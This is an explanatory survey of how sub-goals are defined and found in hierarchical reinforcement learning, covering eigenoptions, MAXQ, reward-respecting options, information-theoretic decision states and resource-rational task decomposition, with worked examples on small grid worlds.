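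Earlier work mainly used eigenoptions to help agents explore. Kotamreddy and Machado tested whether they also help with credit assignment, which is working out which earlier decisions led to a reward. Their "value-aware" agents learned how good each option was for the task, so they could choose options on that basis as well as for exploration. The researchers ran each method 100 times on grids of four and nine rooms, with 6 eigenoptions on the smaller grid and 24 on the larger. In nearly all combinations of start and goal, the value-aware agents learned to reach the goal faster than agents that used eigenoptions only for exploring. They also outperformed agents with skills for reaching bottlenecks (8 skills on the smaller grid and 24 on the larger).

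That comparison mixes two benefits, since an agent with better options also sees more of the grid. In a second experiment, Kotamreddy and Machado had the agents take only single moves while learning, but still updated the estimated values of the options. The agents could use the options only in a separate test after each episode. Agents with eigenoptions did better at first than those with bottleneck options, but could stay on inefficient routes for longer. This is probably because every route between rooms passes through a doorway, so an option that ends there is often part of the best route, while one that continues to the far end of a room may overshoot.

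The results were less clear when the agents had to discover their eigenoptions during learning, adding one every 1,000 steps. On nine rooms, value-aware agents did better in most runs but much worse in a few. In the bad runs, the agent got close to the goal, then switched to another option that led it away. With images of the grid as input and a neural network to estimate values, value-aware agents did only slightly better on nine rooms and no better on four. The evidence that eigenoptions work well therefore seems limited to small environments where someone can compute them in advance.

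The option-critic architecture has no explicit sub-goals. As Sutton and colleagues describe it, the options start random, and the agent gradually adjusts them to increase the reward it earns on the task. In one run on a four-room grid, an option that began at the start was unlikely to stop before a hallway, and another option then continued to the goal. An observer could call the hallway a sub-goal of that agent, but only by looking at where the first option usually stops. Some of the other options looked like random movement in most of the grid and had no obvious target.

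### Planning over the sub-goals

In Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, the sub-goals become the states of a smaller planning problem. The agent learns two numbers for travelling from one sub-goal g to another, g′: the discounted reward r(g,g′) it can expect on the way and the discounted probability Γ(g,g′) of getting there. It then calculates the value of each sub-goal:

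v(g) = max over g′ of [ r(g,g′) + Γ(g,g′) v(g′) ]

The value of an ordinary state likewise comes from the best sub-goal nearby. A sub-goal in this method can cover many states. In a game where the agent steers a ball around obstacles, for example, each of the nine sub-goals was a small region of the board that the ball could enter at any speed.

The agent uses the sub-goals' values as hints and does not have to travel from one sub-goal to the next. Whenever it moves from state s to state s′, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task's reward, where Φ is the estimated value of a state. An earlier theorem shows that this addition leaves the best policies unchanged.

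Suppose the sub-goals on the two-room graph are the doorway, D, and the goal, R1. The doorway's value is 0.9, so the estimates are 0.81 at LM and 0.729 at L1 and L2. A move from L1 to LM earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0, while a move from L1 to L2 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729, or about −0.07. The agent therefore learns on its first step that moving to L2 is a mistake, before it reaches the goal.

In a four-room grid with the hallways and the goal as sub-goals, a learner with these hints found the best route much faster than the same learner without them. Lo and colleagues gave the agent its sub-goals and trained the models in advance, so the experiment tests how useful the sub-goals are but not whether an agent could find them. The method still worked with somewhat poor sub-goals, though very poor ones slowed learning. Misleading hints can delay the agent in finding the best policies, even though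 they don't change which policies are best.

### Finding sub-goals by intervention

Some tasks have sub-goals that depend on one another. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a craftsman who needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe and gets a reward only for the pickaxe. The paper represents the sub-goals as a graph in which an arrow from one sub-goal to another means that achieving the first directly affects the second. The pickaxe is an AND sub-goal because it requires both materials. An OR sub-goal requires only one of the sub-goals with arrows to it, such as reaching a city by either of two roads.

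The agent learns this graph by experiment. Once it has a reliable skill for getting wood, it can intervene, which means getting wood on purpose and then seeing what else becomes possible. To decide which interventions are worth making, Khorasani and colleagues measure a sub-goal's expected causal effect on the final goal:

E[X | do(A = 1), do(B = 0)] − E[X | do(A = 0), do(B = 0)]

X is 1 if the agent has achieved the final goal after a set number of steps, and 0 otherwise. A is the set of sub-goals under test, B is a set that the experiment keeps unachieved, and "do" means the agent sets a variable's value instead of observing it. For example, suppose an agent acting at random with both wood and stone has a 30 per cent chance of making a pickaxe in time. Wood and stone together then have an effect of 0.3, but wood has no effect if the agent can't have stone. Scoring each sub-goal on its own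 could therefore miss that wood is essential.

Khorasani and colleagues prove bounds on how much training is needed when the graph is a tree or a certain type of random graph, and compare them with the training needed by an agent that picks sub-goals at random. They also report that their method needed less training than existing ones on artificial tasks and in the game Minecraft. However, the craftsman knows from the start which resources exist, so the agent is given the candidate sub-goals and discovers only how they are connected. The method also assumes that a sub-goal, once achieved, stays achieved. That excludes cases such as Kenny's loaf and cake, where reaching one sub-goal can use up what he needs for the other.

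### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

A skill that pursues only its own sub-goal may reach it in a way that makes the rest of the task harder. This is the main objection to treating a sub-goal as whatever a skill aims to reach. The problem doesn't arise in the two-room graph because each room has only one exit. But suppose a room has two exits. The near exit is 2 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. The far exit is 4 steps away, and the goal is 3 steps beyond it. A skill that learns to leave the room as quickly as possible will use the near exit, so the journey takes 12 steps instead of 7.

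The two outcomes have standard names from Thomas Dietterich's work on MAXQ, a framework that divides a task into a hierarchy of sub-tasks. A policy is recursively optimal if each sub-task's policy is the best for that sub-task's own reward, given the policies of the sub-tasks below it. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more on the whole task. The 12-step journey is recursively optimal and the 7-step journey is hierarchically optimal.

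MAXQ's division of value shows where the extra steps come from. As Klissarov and colleagues explain, it splits the value of choosing sub-task i in state s into two parts:

q(s,i) = vᵢ(s) + c(s,i)

The first part, vᵢ(s), is the reward the agent earns while completing the sub-task. The second, c(s,i), is the reward it expects afterwards. If every step gives a reward of −1, the total is −2 − 10 = −12 for the near exit and −4 − 3 = −7 for the far exit. The policy for leaving the room maximizes only the first part, so it selects the near exit (−2 rather than −4). The policy above it uses both parts, but it selects only whether to leave the room, not which exit to use.

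A hierarchically optimal route is the best one the hierarchy allows, which may not be the best possible route. If a window offered a 5-step route but no sub-task let the agent climb through it, the hierarchically optimal route would still take 7 steps.

Recursive optimality does make skills easier to reuse. A policy for leaving a room that depends only on the room works for any goal outside the room, so the agent only has to learn it once. A policy that took account of where the agent was going next might have to change with every new goal. The room-only policy can also ignore any part of the state that doesn't affect getting out.

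The loss came from a sub-goal that treated the two exits as equally good, and one way to avoid it is to choose more precise sub-goals. With separate skills for the near and far exits, each skill can take the shortest path to its own exit, and the policy above them can compare −12 with −7. But more sub-goals mean more skills to learn and more options to evaluate, and it may be hard to tell in advance which differences between exits will matter.

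### Reward-respecting sub-tasks

Sutton and colleagues respond to the problem by changing what a skill tries to maximise. In their approach, a sub-task has a reward to collect on the way and a stopping value that depends on where the skill stops. Many methods for creating options differ only in these two choices:

| Skill | Reward on the way | Value for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to a target | −1 per step | 0 at the target; stopping elsewhere ruled out |
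| Eigenoption | change in the eigenvector's number | 0 |
| Reward-respecting option | the task's own reward | estimated value of the state, plus a bonus |

The bonus encourages the skill to stop where some feature of the state is high, such as being in a hallway. For feature i, the bonus for stopping in state s is

(w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) xᵢ(s)

where xᵢ(s) is how strongly the state has the feature, wᵢ is the weight the agent currently gives that feature in estimating values, and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest weights the feature has had. The skill therefore prepares the agent for times when the feature is worth a lot.

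Sutton and colleagues compared two skills on a grid of two rooms, where the agent lost 1 unit of reward for each step on a patch of floor between the start and the hallway. A shortest-path skill went straight across the patch, while a reward-respecting skill took a longer way round. Compared with using single actions alone, adding the reward-respecting skill made planning much faster and adding the shortest-path skill made it slower, even though both skills led to the same hallway. Whether the hallway helps as a sub-goal therefore depends on how the skill gets there.

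The skill's path also depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus weight of 1, the skill avoided the patch, but with a weight of 100 it took the shortest path again, because reaching the hallway was worth more than anything it lost on the way. With any of these weights, the hallway is a preference rather than a fixed target. For example, with a weight of 1, an agent in the second room went back to the hallway if it was nearby, but went to the final goal if that was closer.

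In a larger test, Sutton and colleagues used a four-room grid where a third of moves went the wrong way. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and options from the option-critic. The option-critic did poorly, partly because it had learned little about states it rarely visited, which the planner also used. Planning with single actions started slowly but ended slightly ahead of every other method. Sutton and colleagues think this lead may not be significant, because the scores were the planner's own estimates of value, and some were higher than any policy could achieve.

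A reward-respecting skill can solve the two-exit problem if the agent already has good estimates of the values at the exits. Suppose the agent gets the same bonus for leaving by either exit and correctly estimates the value at the near exit as −10 and at the far exit as −3. The far exit then has the higher total, at −7 plus the bonus compared with −12 plus the bonus. But an agent that has just started learning may estimate both values as zero, and then the near exit has the higher total, at −2 plus the bonus compared with −4 plus the bonus. In the two-room experiments, the estimates were still zero when the agent learned its skills, so the benefit came from avoiding negative rewards on the way to the hallway. The experiments do not show that the method would choose well between exits before the agent knows where they lead.

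### Reconsidering a skill before it ends

Some of the loss arises because the agent runs each skill to the end, even though a chance event along the way can make another skill better. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate this loss from the reward the agent may also lose because it learned its higher-level policy on the assumption that it would have to finish each skill.

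They give a grid example in which each step costs 1. The average number of steps to finish is:

| How the agent learned to choose skills | Runs each skill to its end | Reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting to run each skill to its end | 12 | 11 |
| Expecting to reconsider at every step | 14 | 8 |

Letting the first agent change its choice of skill saves only one step, and training it to expect this saves three more. An agent does worst when it chooses skills expecting to be able to change them and then can't.

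Liu and Jing prove that, in a two-level hierarchy, a policy that is optimal for the way it commits to skills never gets worse if it reconsiders at every step. In deeper hierarchies, this is guaranteed only if any sub-task available lower down is also available higher up. Otherwise, taking decisions away from a lower level can reduce the return. They still recommend committing to skills while collecting experience, since sticking with a skill can take the agent to places it would rarely reach one step at a time.

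If the agent had only one skill for leaving the room with two exits, reconsidering would not help. It could stop halfway to the near exit and choose again, but it would choose the same skill. Liu and Jing's method keeps the set of sub-tasks fixed, so it can correct the timing of a sub-goal's pursuit but not the sub-goal itself.

### Sub-goals that must not spoil one another

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that sub-goals differ in kind from final goals. In their example, someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake has run out of cocoa powder. This person doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if it melts just after they buy the cocoa, the cocoa is no use. Getting cocoa as a sub-goal therefore includes unstated constraints, such as not breaking the eggs in the rush to the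 shop, that would not apply if getting cocoa were the final goal.

The constraints become broader in a restaurant. A chef whose final goal is the restaurant's success does not know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef has reason not to waste ingredients that might be useful. Other chefs are working on other dishes at the same time, so baking the cake well includes leaving the eggs where they can find them or telling them where the eggs are. Wentworth and Lorell connect this to corrigibility, the property of an AI system that does not resist correction or get in people's way. They suggest building a system with only considerate goals of this kind and no final goal at the top.

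The kitchen examples are convincing, but their constraints come from the final goal. The chef looks after the other chefs' work because they all serve the same restaurant, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that the same chef might not care about a taxi driver in another city. They hope the constraints would extend to people with other aims because some resources, such as clean plates and counter space, are useful for most goals. An AI system that avoided using up such resources would stay out of most people's way, whatever they wanted. It is an open question whether goals overlap enough for this to work, and removing the final goal would also remove the original reason for the constraints.

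The chef's behaviour also has a simpler explanation. Before each action, the chef could check whether the cake will still be possible afterwards. The sub-goal would then be just to have cocoa, without "do not break the eggs" as part of it, and the chef would protect the eggs by planning with the whole task in mind.

An option that earns a reward only for having cocoa has neither the constraint nor the check. If running to the shop is faster but breaks the eggs, the option will still learn to run. A reward-respecting option can do better if the agent has already learned what eggs are worth, because its stopping value is then lower for cocoa with broken eggs than for cocoa with whole ones. Wentworth and Lorell leave open how to write such constraints in general, and propose starting with particular optimisation problems and how they divide into parts.

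## Sub-goals as points where an agent needs new information about its goal

An agent can learn a skill for getting cocoa only if a person or an algorithm has picked cocoa as a target. Van Dijk and colleagues object to the usual approach, in which a designer decides what a good sub-goal looks like in a particular domain, such as a narrow passage in a maze, and then builds a method for finding it. Each method speeds up learning on some tasks, but the methods rest on different assumptions, and by 2010 hardly anyone had compared them.

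Van Dijk and colleagues base their alternative on what the agent needs to know about its goal. When a bee flies out for food, it at first only has to consider which patch of flowers it is heading for. When it gets there, it has to consider the individual flowers. They treat reaching the patch as a sub-goal because the bee's next move depends on a detail of its goal that it could ignore until then.

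This assumes that agents use information sparingly. The retina of a resting blowfly accounts for about 10 per cent of the fly's energy use, and the human brain for about 20 per cent of ours, so natural selection should favour organisms that process no more information than they need. Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, answers two objections to this assumption. The first is that the brain has more neurons at its higher levels, which suggests that it adds redundancy instead of removing it. He replies that the brain can store important information redundantly and still discard what is unimportant, and that redundancy increases the energy needed for each bit it keeps. The second is that some senses work close to the limits of physics, such as the receptors in a toad's eye that can respond to a single photon. He replies that cavefish have lost their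 eyes, so evolution does not always favour more information. These replies make the assumption plausible, though they don't show that any animal chooses its route using the fewest possible bits.

### Relevant goal information

Relevant goal information is the least information about its goal that an agent must use in choosing actions to reach a given level of reward. To find it, van Dijk and colleagues look for the policy π(a|s,g) that minimises

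I(G;A|S) − β E[U(S,G,A)]

The first term is the information that the agent's goal and action share once its state is known. In the second term, U(s,g,a) is the expected discounted reward when an agent with goal g takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

The number β sets how much information the agent will use to gain reward. With β = 10, the agent will use another bit if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.1. With β = 0, reward doesn't matter and the agent can ignore its goal. As β grows without limit, the policy becomes optimal, and I(G;A|S) becomes the least information about the goal that an agent needs to act optimally.

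The best policy has the form

π(a|s,g) = p(a|s) exp[β U(s,g,a)] / Z

where p(a|s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, averaged over its goals, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The thesis prints −β in this formula, but its own derivation gives +β, and a minus sign would favour the worst actions.) The agent therefore does what it usually does in that state, except where its present goal makes another action worth more.

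Both p(a|s) and U depend on the policy, so a program has to find the solution iteratively. It starts with any policy, averages it over the goals to get p(a|s), and calculates U. It then puts both into the formula to get a new policy, and repeats the process from there until the policy stops changing.

Suppose an agent is at the doorway, D, on the two-room graph with R1 as its goal. If it gets a reward of 1 on arrival, has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and behaves optimally after this move, going to RM is worth 0.9 and going to LM is worth 0.729. Over all goals, the two moves are equally common. The formula gives the move to RM a probability of 0.5 when β = 0, about 0.85 when β = 10, and more than 0.99 when β = 30. At β = 10, the agent uses about 0.4 bits of goal information at D, while making the correct move every time takes 1 bit.

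Since the graph has only one best move towards each goal, the goal information in a state is simply the entropy of that move if the agent always acts optimally. If the agent is at LM and its goal is equally likely to be any of the other six states, it should move to L1 for one goal, to L2 for another and to D for the remaining four. The entropy is

2 × (1/6) log₂ 6 + (4/6) log₂ (6/4) ≈ 1.25 bits

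RM has the same score by symmetry. At D, three goals lie on each side, so the agent needs 1 bit. At L1, the agent moves to L2 only if L2 is its goal and to LM for the other five goals, so it needs 0.65 bits. The other inner states also score 0.65. Averaged over the seven states, the agent needs about 0.87 bits to choose a move, compared with 2.58 bits to identify one of six goals.

The gap was much wider in a larger grid of rooms, where van Dijk found that an optimal agent needed on average only 1.06 of the 9.4 bits that identify its goal. An agent with four possible actions never needs more than 2 bits about its goal to choose one in a given state, however many goals there are.

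### New goal information

A high score does not make a state a sub-goal, because the agent may have been using the same information for several moves already. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore measure how much of it is new:

I(G;Aₜ | A₀,…,Aₜ₋₁, sₜ) = H(G | A₀,…,Aₜ₋₁, sₜ) − H(G | A₀,…,Aₜ, sₜ)

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the goal that remains for an observer who knows the agent's earlier actions and current state. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows the agent's next action. The difference is the information about the goal that the agent needs now but did not use in its earlier actions.

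Suppose an agent starts at L1 and is heading for R1. Its first move, to LM, requires 0.65 bits of information about its goal. When it arrives at LM, L2 is no longer a possible goal, since the agent would have gone there directly. If its goal is still ahead, it must be D, RM, R1 or R2. The next move is to D in every case, so the agent needs no new information at LM. It needs none at D either, because all the remaining goals lie to the right. When it enters RM with its goal still ahead, the goal may be R1 or R2, and the agent needs 1 bit to choose between them.

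| State | Goal information | New goal information on arrival, with the goal still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| LM | 1.25 bits | 1 bit from D; none from L1 or L2 |
| RM | 1.25 bits | 1 bit from D; none from R1 or R2 |
| D | 1 bit | none |
| L1, L2, R1, R2 | 0.65 bits | not on the way to any other state |

The sub-goal is therefore the state just past the doorway, in the room the agent is entering. The doorway itself has the highest betweenness on the graph, but the agent needs no new information there because it has already committed to crossing. The same state can be a sub-goal for an agent coming from one side but not from the other, which no measure of the map alone would show.

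These figures leave out the information an agent needs to recognise that it has reached its goal. If stopping counted as an action, the agent from L1 would need 0.72 bits at LM, 0.81 at D and 1.58 at RM. RM would still score highest, but every state on the way would have a positive score, so identifying sub-goals would require a threshold. Van Dijk and colleagues require a "significant qualitative change" in the task but set no threshold.

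### The six-room experiment

Van Dijk and colleagues tried both measures on a grid of six rooms joined by doorways. The agent could move north, east, south or west, and a move into a wall had no effect. Every goal was equally likely. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and γ was 0.9.

They varied β to find the best expected reward for each amount of goal information. More information always brought more reward, but the gains shrank. With half the information that optimal behaviour requires, the agent achieved close to 90 per cent of the maximum reward. An agent with little capacity for thinking about its goal can therefore do nearly as well as one with plenty, at least in this grid.

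They then calculated the goal information in each square under the optimal policy. It was higher in the middle of the grid than at the edges, because from the middle the goal could lie in any direction. An agent in a remote square usually has to head the same way whatever its goal is. Doorways often scored lower than the squares next to them, since only two moves make sense there. The two-room graph has the same pattern, with 1 bit at D and 1.25 bits at each mouth. Goal information peaked locally in front of doorways, sometimes several squares away, and especially at crossing points, where lines from different doorways meet. The agent's paths tended to run from one peak to the next.

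The second measure separated squares that the first had scored almost equally. The agent needed the most goal information at two squares, but it needed far more new information at the one in front of a doorway than at the other. Across the grid, it needed the most new information at doorways and corners. These results are averages over sequences of up to five moves, so they provide little evidence about what an agent needs late in a long journey.

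Van Dijk later added a measure of the information that the agent can drop:

I(G;Eₜ₋₁ | Aₜ, sₜ)

Here Eₜ₋₁ is the record of the agent's earlier states and actions. An agent crossing to another room needs to know which doorway to use. Once it is in the doorway, it no longer needs that information, but it needs to know where in the new room its goal is. In a six-room grid, the agent took up new information and dropped old information around the doorways. At the crossing points it also took up new information, but there was no matching peak in the information it could drop. He concludes that there are two types of natural sub-goal, one where the agent exchanges information and one where it only adds some.

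That distinction depends on the layout. On the two-room graph, the agent never drops information about its goal by this measure, because once you know where it is and which way it is about to go, its earlier moves reveal nothing more about the goal. Entering RM from D is therefore a sub-goal of the second type, even though the agent has just come through a doorway. In larger rooms the agent may drop some information. Van Dijk suggests a link with experiments in which people forgot things when they walked through a door, but he did not test it.

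He also studied agents that can remember only which of a few categories their goal belongs to. The method chooses the categories that keep the most information relevant to the agent's actions. In grids of four, six and nine similar rooms, the agent used its memory most fully when there were as many categories as rooms. With six categories in the six-room grid, the categories closely matched the rooms. When the six rooms differed in size, seven categories worked best because the method split a large room in two. As with the bee's patch, the agent can head for such a category before it considers anything more precise.

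### Committing late and hiding the goal

When several routes are equally short, using as little goal information as possible affects which one an agent takes. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be three squares north and three east, or three north and three west. An agent that goes north first needs no goal information for three moves and 1 bit on the fourth. An agent that picks at random among the shortest routes uses half a bit on its first move. Both arrive after six moves, but only the first has a clear point, the fourth move, at which it starts to need goal information.

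Van Dijk and colleagues describe this as least commitment, a term from planning for putting off choices until they are necessary. The agent prefers actions that are right for as many goals as possible, so if its goal changed on the way, its actions so far would be more likely to have been optimal for the new one. On this reading, the peaks at the crossing points mark where the agent can no longer put off choosing a room. Empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what it will later sense, produces a similar drive in agents without a particular goal.

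One objection is that late decisions can be dangerous, as when a driver steers into a corner at the last moment. Van Dijk and colleagues reply that the reward function should include this risk. A policy that risks a crash would then have a lower expected reward, and an agent with a high β would not choose it.

Because mutual information is symmetric, the measure can also be read as how much an agent's actions reveal about its goal. The courier who turned left whatever the address revealed nothing about it, and an agent that uses little information about its goal likewise reveals little to an onlooker. While the agent walks north, an onlooker cannot tell whether it will turn east or west. At a crossing point, its next move rules out every goal in the room it turns away from. The agent does not have to intend to hide its goal, and where there is only one best route, as on the two-room graph,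 it can't hide its goal without taking a worse route.

Van Dijk found that the same pressure to save information makes behaviour look ritualised. When he plotted where the agent spent its time, the squares it visited most formed a lattice in line with the doorways. An agent that chose at random among equally good moves spread its visits more evenly. An agent uses the least information about its goal when it acts in nearly the same way for every goal, so Van Dijk's agent kept to common paths and left them only when it had to. Saving information therefore gives an agent a reason to go to crossing points, even though no wall forces it to use them.

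### From transition states to skills

*Grounding subgoals in information transitions* treats the states where an agent needs new information about its goal as sub-goals for a whole class of tasks, and uses them to build a hierarchical policy of options automatically.

On the two-room graph, such an option could start at L1, L2, LM or D and stop at RM. To get from L1 to R1, the agent would make two decisions, to run the option and then to step to R1. It would make three if the option stopped at the doorway. While the option runs, the agent can ignore whether its goal is R1 or R2. The start set matters because whether an option stops depends on the agent's current state, not on where the agent came from. If the option could also start at R1, it would stop at RM even though the agent had no new decision to make there.

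Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, brought the idea to agents that learn with neural networks. They credit the 2011 work with first connecting the information between actions and goals to the structure of decisions, but they use the result to guide exploration instead of to build options. Their agent maximises

E[r] − β I(A;G|S)

where r is reward. Here β is the price of information, so a high β makes the agent more economical, whereas in van Dijk's formula a high β makes it less so.

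The penalty pushes the agent towards a default policy, which is its average behaviour over all goals. Goyal and colleagues call a state a decision state if the agent has to depart from its default there. They compare this to driving: you turn at a familiar junction out of habit on the way to work, but have to override the habit if you are going somewhere else. They measure the departure for a particular goal g by the divergence

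D_KL[π(A|s,g) ‖ π₀(A|s)]

whose average over goals is the goal information in that state. On the two-room graph with R1 as the goal, an optimal agent's divergence is 0.26 bits at L1, 0.58 at LM, 1 at D and 2.58 at RM. RM comes first, as it does for new goal information. D comes second because the default policy does not take into account that the agent has just arrived from the left.

Goyal and colleagues first tested whether the penalty helps an agent cope with larger environments. In one task, the agent looked for an object in a grid of nine rooms and could see only part of its surroundings. After training in small rooms, it found the object in 61 per cent of attempts in the largest rooms, compared with 36 per cent for a standard agent. An agent with the same network but no penalty succeeded in 24 per cent, so the network's design does not explain the gain. The agent trained with the penalty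 had learned to stay near the middle of rooms and go straight from doorway to doorway. In another task it learned to follow walls. These habits are useful in a large maze and could explain the results on their own, whether or not decision states make good sub-goals.

The second experiment is closer to that question. Goyal and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with two rooms and froze the part of its network that processed the goal. A new agent then explored other mazes and received a bonus for visiting states where this part carried a lot of information about the goal. The bonus shrank with repeated visits. With three rooms, the new agent succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 95 per cent for agents rewarded for visiting rare states or for curiosity. With five rooms, it succeeded in 85 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the curious agent and none for the agent that sought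 out rare states. However, the other methods could not use earlier practice on similar mazes. The experiment shows that what the first agent learned was useful to the second, but a comparison with a bonus for visiting bottlenecks, learned from the same practice mazes, would have been a fairer test of whether information identifies better sub-goals.

Goyal and colleagues argue against bottlenecks using a T-shaped maze, where the agent starts at the bottom and its goal is at either end of the top. They say that every square is a bottleneck because it lies on a route to a goal, while only the junction is a decision state. This is a good objection to defining a sub-goal as a state that lies on many rewarded paths. It is weaker against Şimşek and Barto's rule, which selects states with higher betweenness than their neighbours. If each of the three arms has three squares, the junction has a betweenness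 of 27 and each of its neighbours has 14, so this rule also selects only the junction. But if betweenness counts only the agent's two actual journeys, the junction ties with the squares below it, although it is still the only square where the agent needs new information about its goal.

Both methods need someone to supply goals during training. Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) drop this requirement. Their agent learns options for reliably reaching a varied set of states, and these options take the place of goals. Its sub-goals are the states where it needs a lot of information about which option it is carrying out. The researchers report that these sub-goals led to better exploration in difficult grids than sub-goals from earlier methods that were given goals.

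### Agents with a single goal

If an agent only ever wants R1, its goal has zero entropy, so both measures are zero in every state. But an agent at L1 still has to get to the doorway to reach R1, so the doorway is a sub-goal in the ordinary sense. The account therefore identifies sub-goals only for agents that could have had a different goal.

Van Dijk argues that any organism that can switch between coherent patterns of behaviour, even the nematode worm *C. elegans*, must have some internal representation related to a goal. If he is right, agents with a single goal are rare in nature, so the problem arises less often, but it remains unsolved for those agents.

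The measure can also miss a sub-goal when the agent has several possible goals. Suppose the doorway is locked, the key is at L2, and an agent starts at L1 with a goal that is always R1 or R2. It has to go to L2, then through LM and D, and it needs no goal information until it reaches RM. Getting the key is an obvious sub-goal, but it scores zero because both goals require it. The measure detects where the agent's plans for different goals separate, so it detects a step shared by all of them only if they separate right after it.

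An agent with a single goal can still need information about where it is. In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2022) measure this as "decision information", the information an agent processes to get from its start to its goal. Each move in their grids also carries a penalty of 1. An agent that can keep going north until it arrives needs no information about its position on the way. If processing information is heavily penalized, an agent may prefer a longer route that is simpler or safer to follow, so this penalty changes which states are effectively close together.

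Archer and colleagues consider splitting a route at a sub-goal that the agent can visit on its way to the final goal at no extra information cost. They call such routes infodesics, after geodesics, the shortest paths on a curved surface. In the earlier account, an agent reaches a sub-goal when it has to take in new information. Under Archer and colleagues' criterion, an intermediate state on a straight walk north could qualify, although the agent has nothing to decide there.

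### What the modeller still has to choose

Van Dijk and colleagues' method needs someone to supply the goals and their probabilities, as with the weights in betweenness. They say it needs none of the assumptions about structure that designers make elsewhere, because it does not depend on the domain or on how the agent works. Nobody programs it to look for doorways, but its results depend on the goals and probabilities supplied. If an agent in the left room always wants R1 or R2, goal information at LM is zero, though it was 1.25 bits when every goal was possible. At RM it is 1 bit if the two goals are equally likely, but only 0.47 bits if the agent wants R1 nine times out of ten.

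Assumptions about goals may be easier to defend than assumptions about what a good sub-goal looks like. For example, a biologist can observe how often an animal looks for food, water or shelter. But for an artificial agent that will face unknown tasks, the goal probabilities are much closer to a guess, and treating all goals as equally likely is also an assumption.

The value of β is another choice. With β = 0 there are no sub-goals, and at low values an agent may decide that some distinctions between goals aren't worth the information. The usual solution is to let β grow without limit, which gives a definite answer for an agent that acts optimally, but people and animals often don't. For suboptimal agents, the result also depends on the relative penalties on information about the goal and about the state. Van Dijk found that such agents could make up for knowing less about their goal by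 knowing more about where they were, or vice versa, without losing reward.

The measures become harder to calculate as journeys get longer. With four possible actions, there are 1,024 sequences of five actions and about a trillion of twenty. Van Dijk instead estimates new goal information by sampling sequences. The program draws a goal, lets the agent act, and after each action uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every possible goal. The average fall in the entropy of these probabilities at a state estimates how much new information the agent needs there. Sampling avoids listing every sequence but still requires the agent's policy for every goal.

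InfoBot can handle larger problems because it does not calculate the information exactly. One neural network turns the goal and the state into a code, and a second uses the code and the state to choose an action. The code always carries at least as much information about the goal as the action does, so Goyal and colleagues penalise an upper bound on the code's information. A state can therefore score highly because the code contains details of the goal that do not affect the agent's action.

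All these methods also assume that the states stay the same when the goal changes. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions this for people and animals. Someone trying to cross a busy road should pay attention to the crossing and the pedestrian signal, but someone trying to hail a taxi should look at which vehicles are coming and whether they are free. If S stands for what the person notices, then S reveals the goal, and I(G;A|S) can be zero even though the goal determines what the person does. Defining S as the full state of the street avoids this, but the measure then leaves out the information the person used to decide where to look.

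## Sub-goals as a way to make planning cheaper

An agent that only ever wants R1 has no sub-goals according to the information measures, but it still has to work out a route, and that takes effort. Suppose you want to walk from your office to a post office you rarely visit. You could plan the whole route at once, or head for a café roughly on the way and work out the rest from there. The café is a sub-goal because it makes planning easier, even if going past it adds a few steps.

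Correa and colleagues formalize this idea as resource-rational task decomposition, which defines the best sub-goals as those that give the best trade-off between the quality of a plan and the computation needed to find it. On this view, an agent that could compute without using time or resources would not need sub-goals, although it would still have to walk through the doorway to reach R1.

### Three levels of planning

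At the lowest level, a search algorithm looks for a plan π from a state s to a sub-goal z. (Here π is a sequence of states, not a policy.) The value of this step is

R_Alg(s,z) = Σ P_Alg(π,t | s,z) [R(π) − t]

where the sum runs over plans and run-times. "Alg" stands for the algorithm, and P_Alg is the probability that it returns plan π after a run-time of t. R(π) is minus the length of the plan. A plan of 4 moves that took 6 steps of search therefore scores −10. The formula takes an average because some algorithms make random choices.

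At the next level, the agent chooses which sub-goals to visit, and in what order, on its way to the final goal g:

V_Z(s,g) = max over z in Z ∪ {g} of [R_Alg(s,z) + V_Z(z,g)]

Z is the set of sub-goals the agent can choose from, and V_Z(g,g) is zero. This is a Bellman equation in which each "action" is a whole search. The agent can always choose g itself, so it can ignore its sub-goals when they don't help.

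The top level scores the set:

V(Z) = Σ p(s,g) V_Z(s,g)

where p(s,g) is the probability that the agent faces the task of getting from s to g. The best set, Z\*, has the highest V(Z). Because the agent uses one set for all its tasks, a railway station in the middle of town is likely to be a better sub-goal than a friend's house on the outskirts, which helps only with visits to that friend.

These equations count one move the same as one step of search, so a detour of three moves is worthwhile if it saves four steps of search. That may be reasonable for a person clicking through a small map. For a computer planning lorry routes, a step of search takes almost no time or money compared with driving a mile, so the equations would need to give search steps less weight than moves.

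### Counting the search on the two-room graph

Breadth-first search visits states in order of their distance from the start. Correa and colleagues count one step for each state that the algorithm takes from its queue, including the start and the target. From L1, the search visits L1, then L2 and LM in either order, then D, then RM, then R1 and R2 in either order. It therefore finds R1 on the sixth or seventh step, which averages 6.5.

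With D as a sub-goal, the first search takes 4 steps. The second search starts over from D and spreads in both directions, so it often covers the left room again before it finds R1. It takes 5.5 steps on average, for a total of 9.5. The sub-goal adds three steps of search without changing the route.

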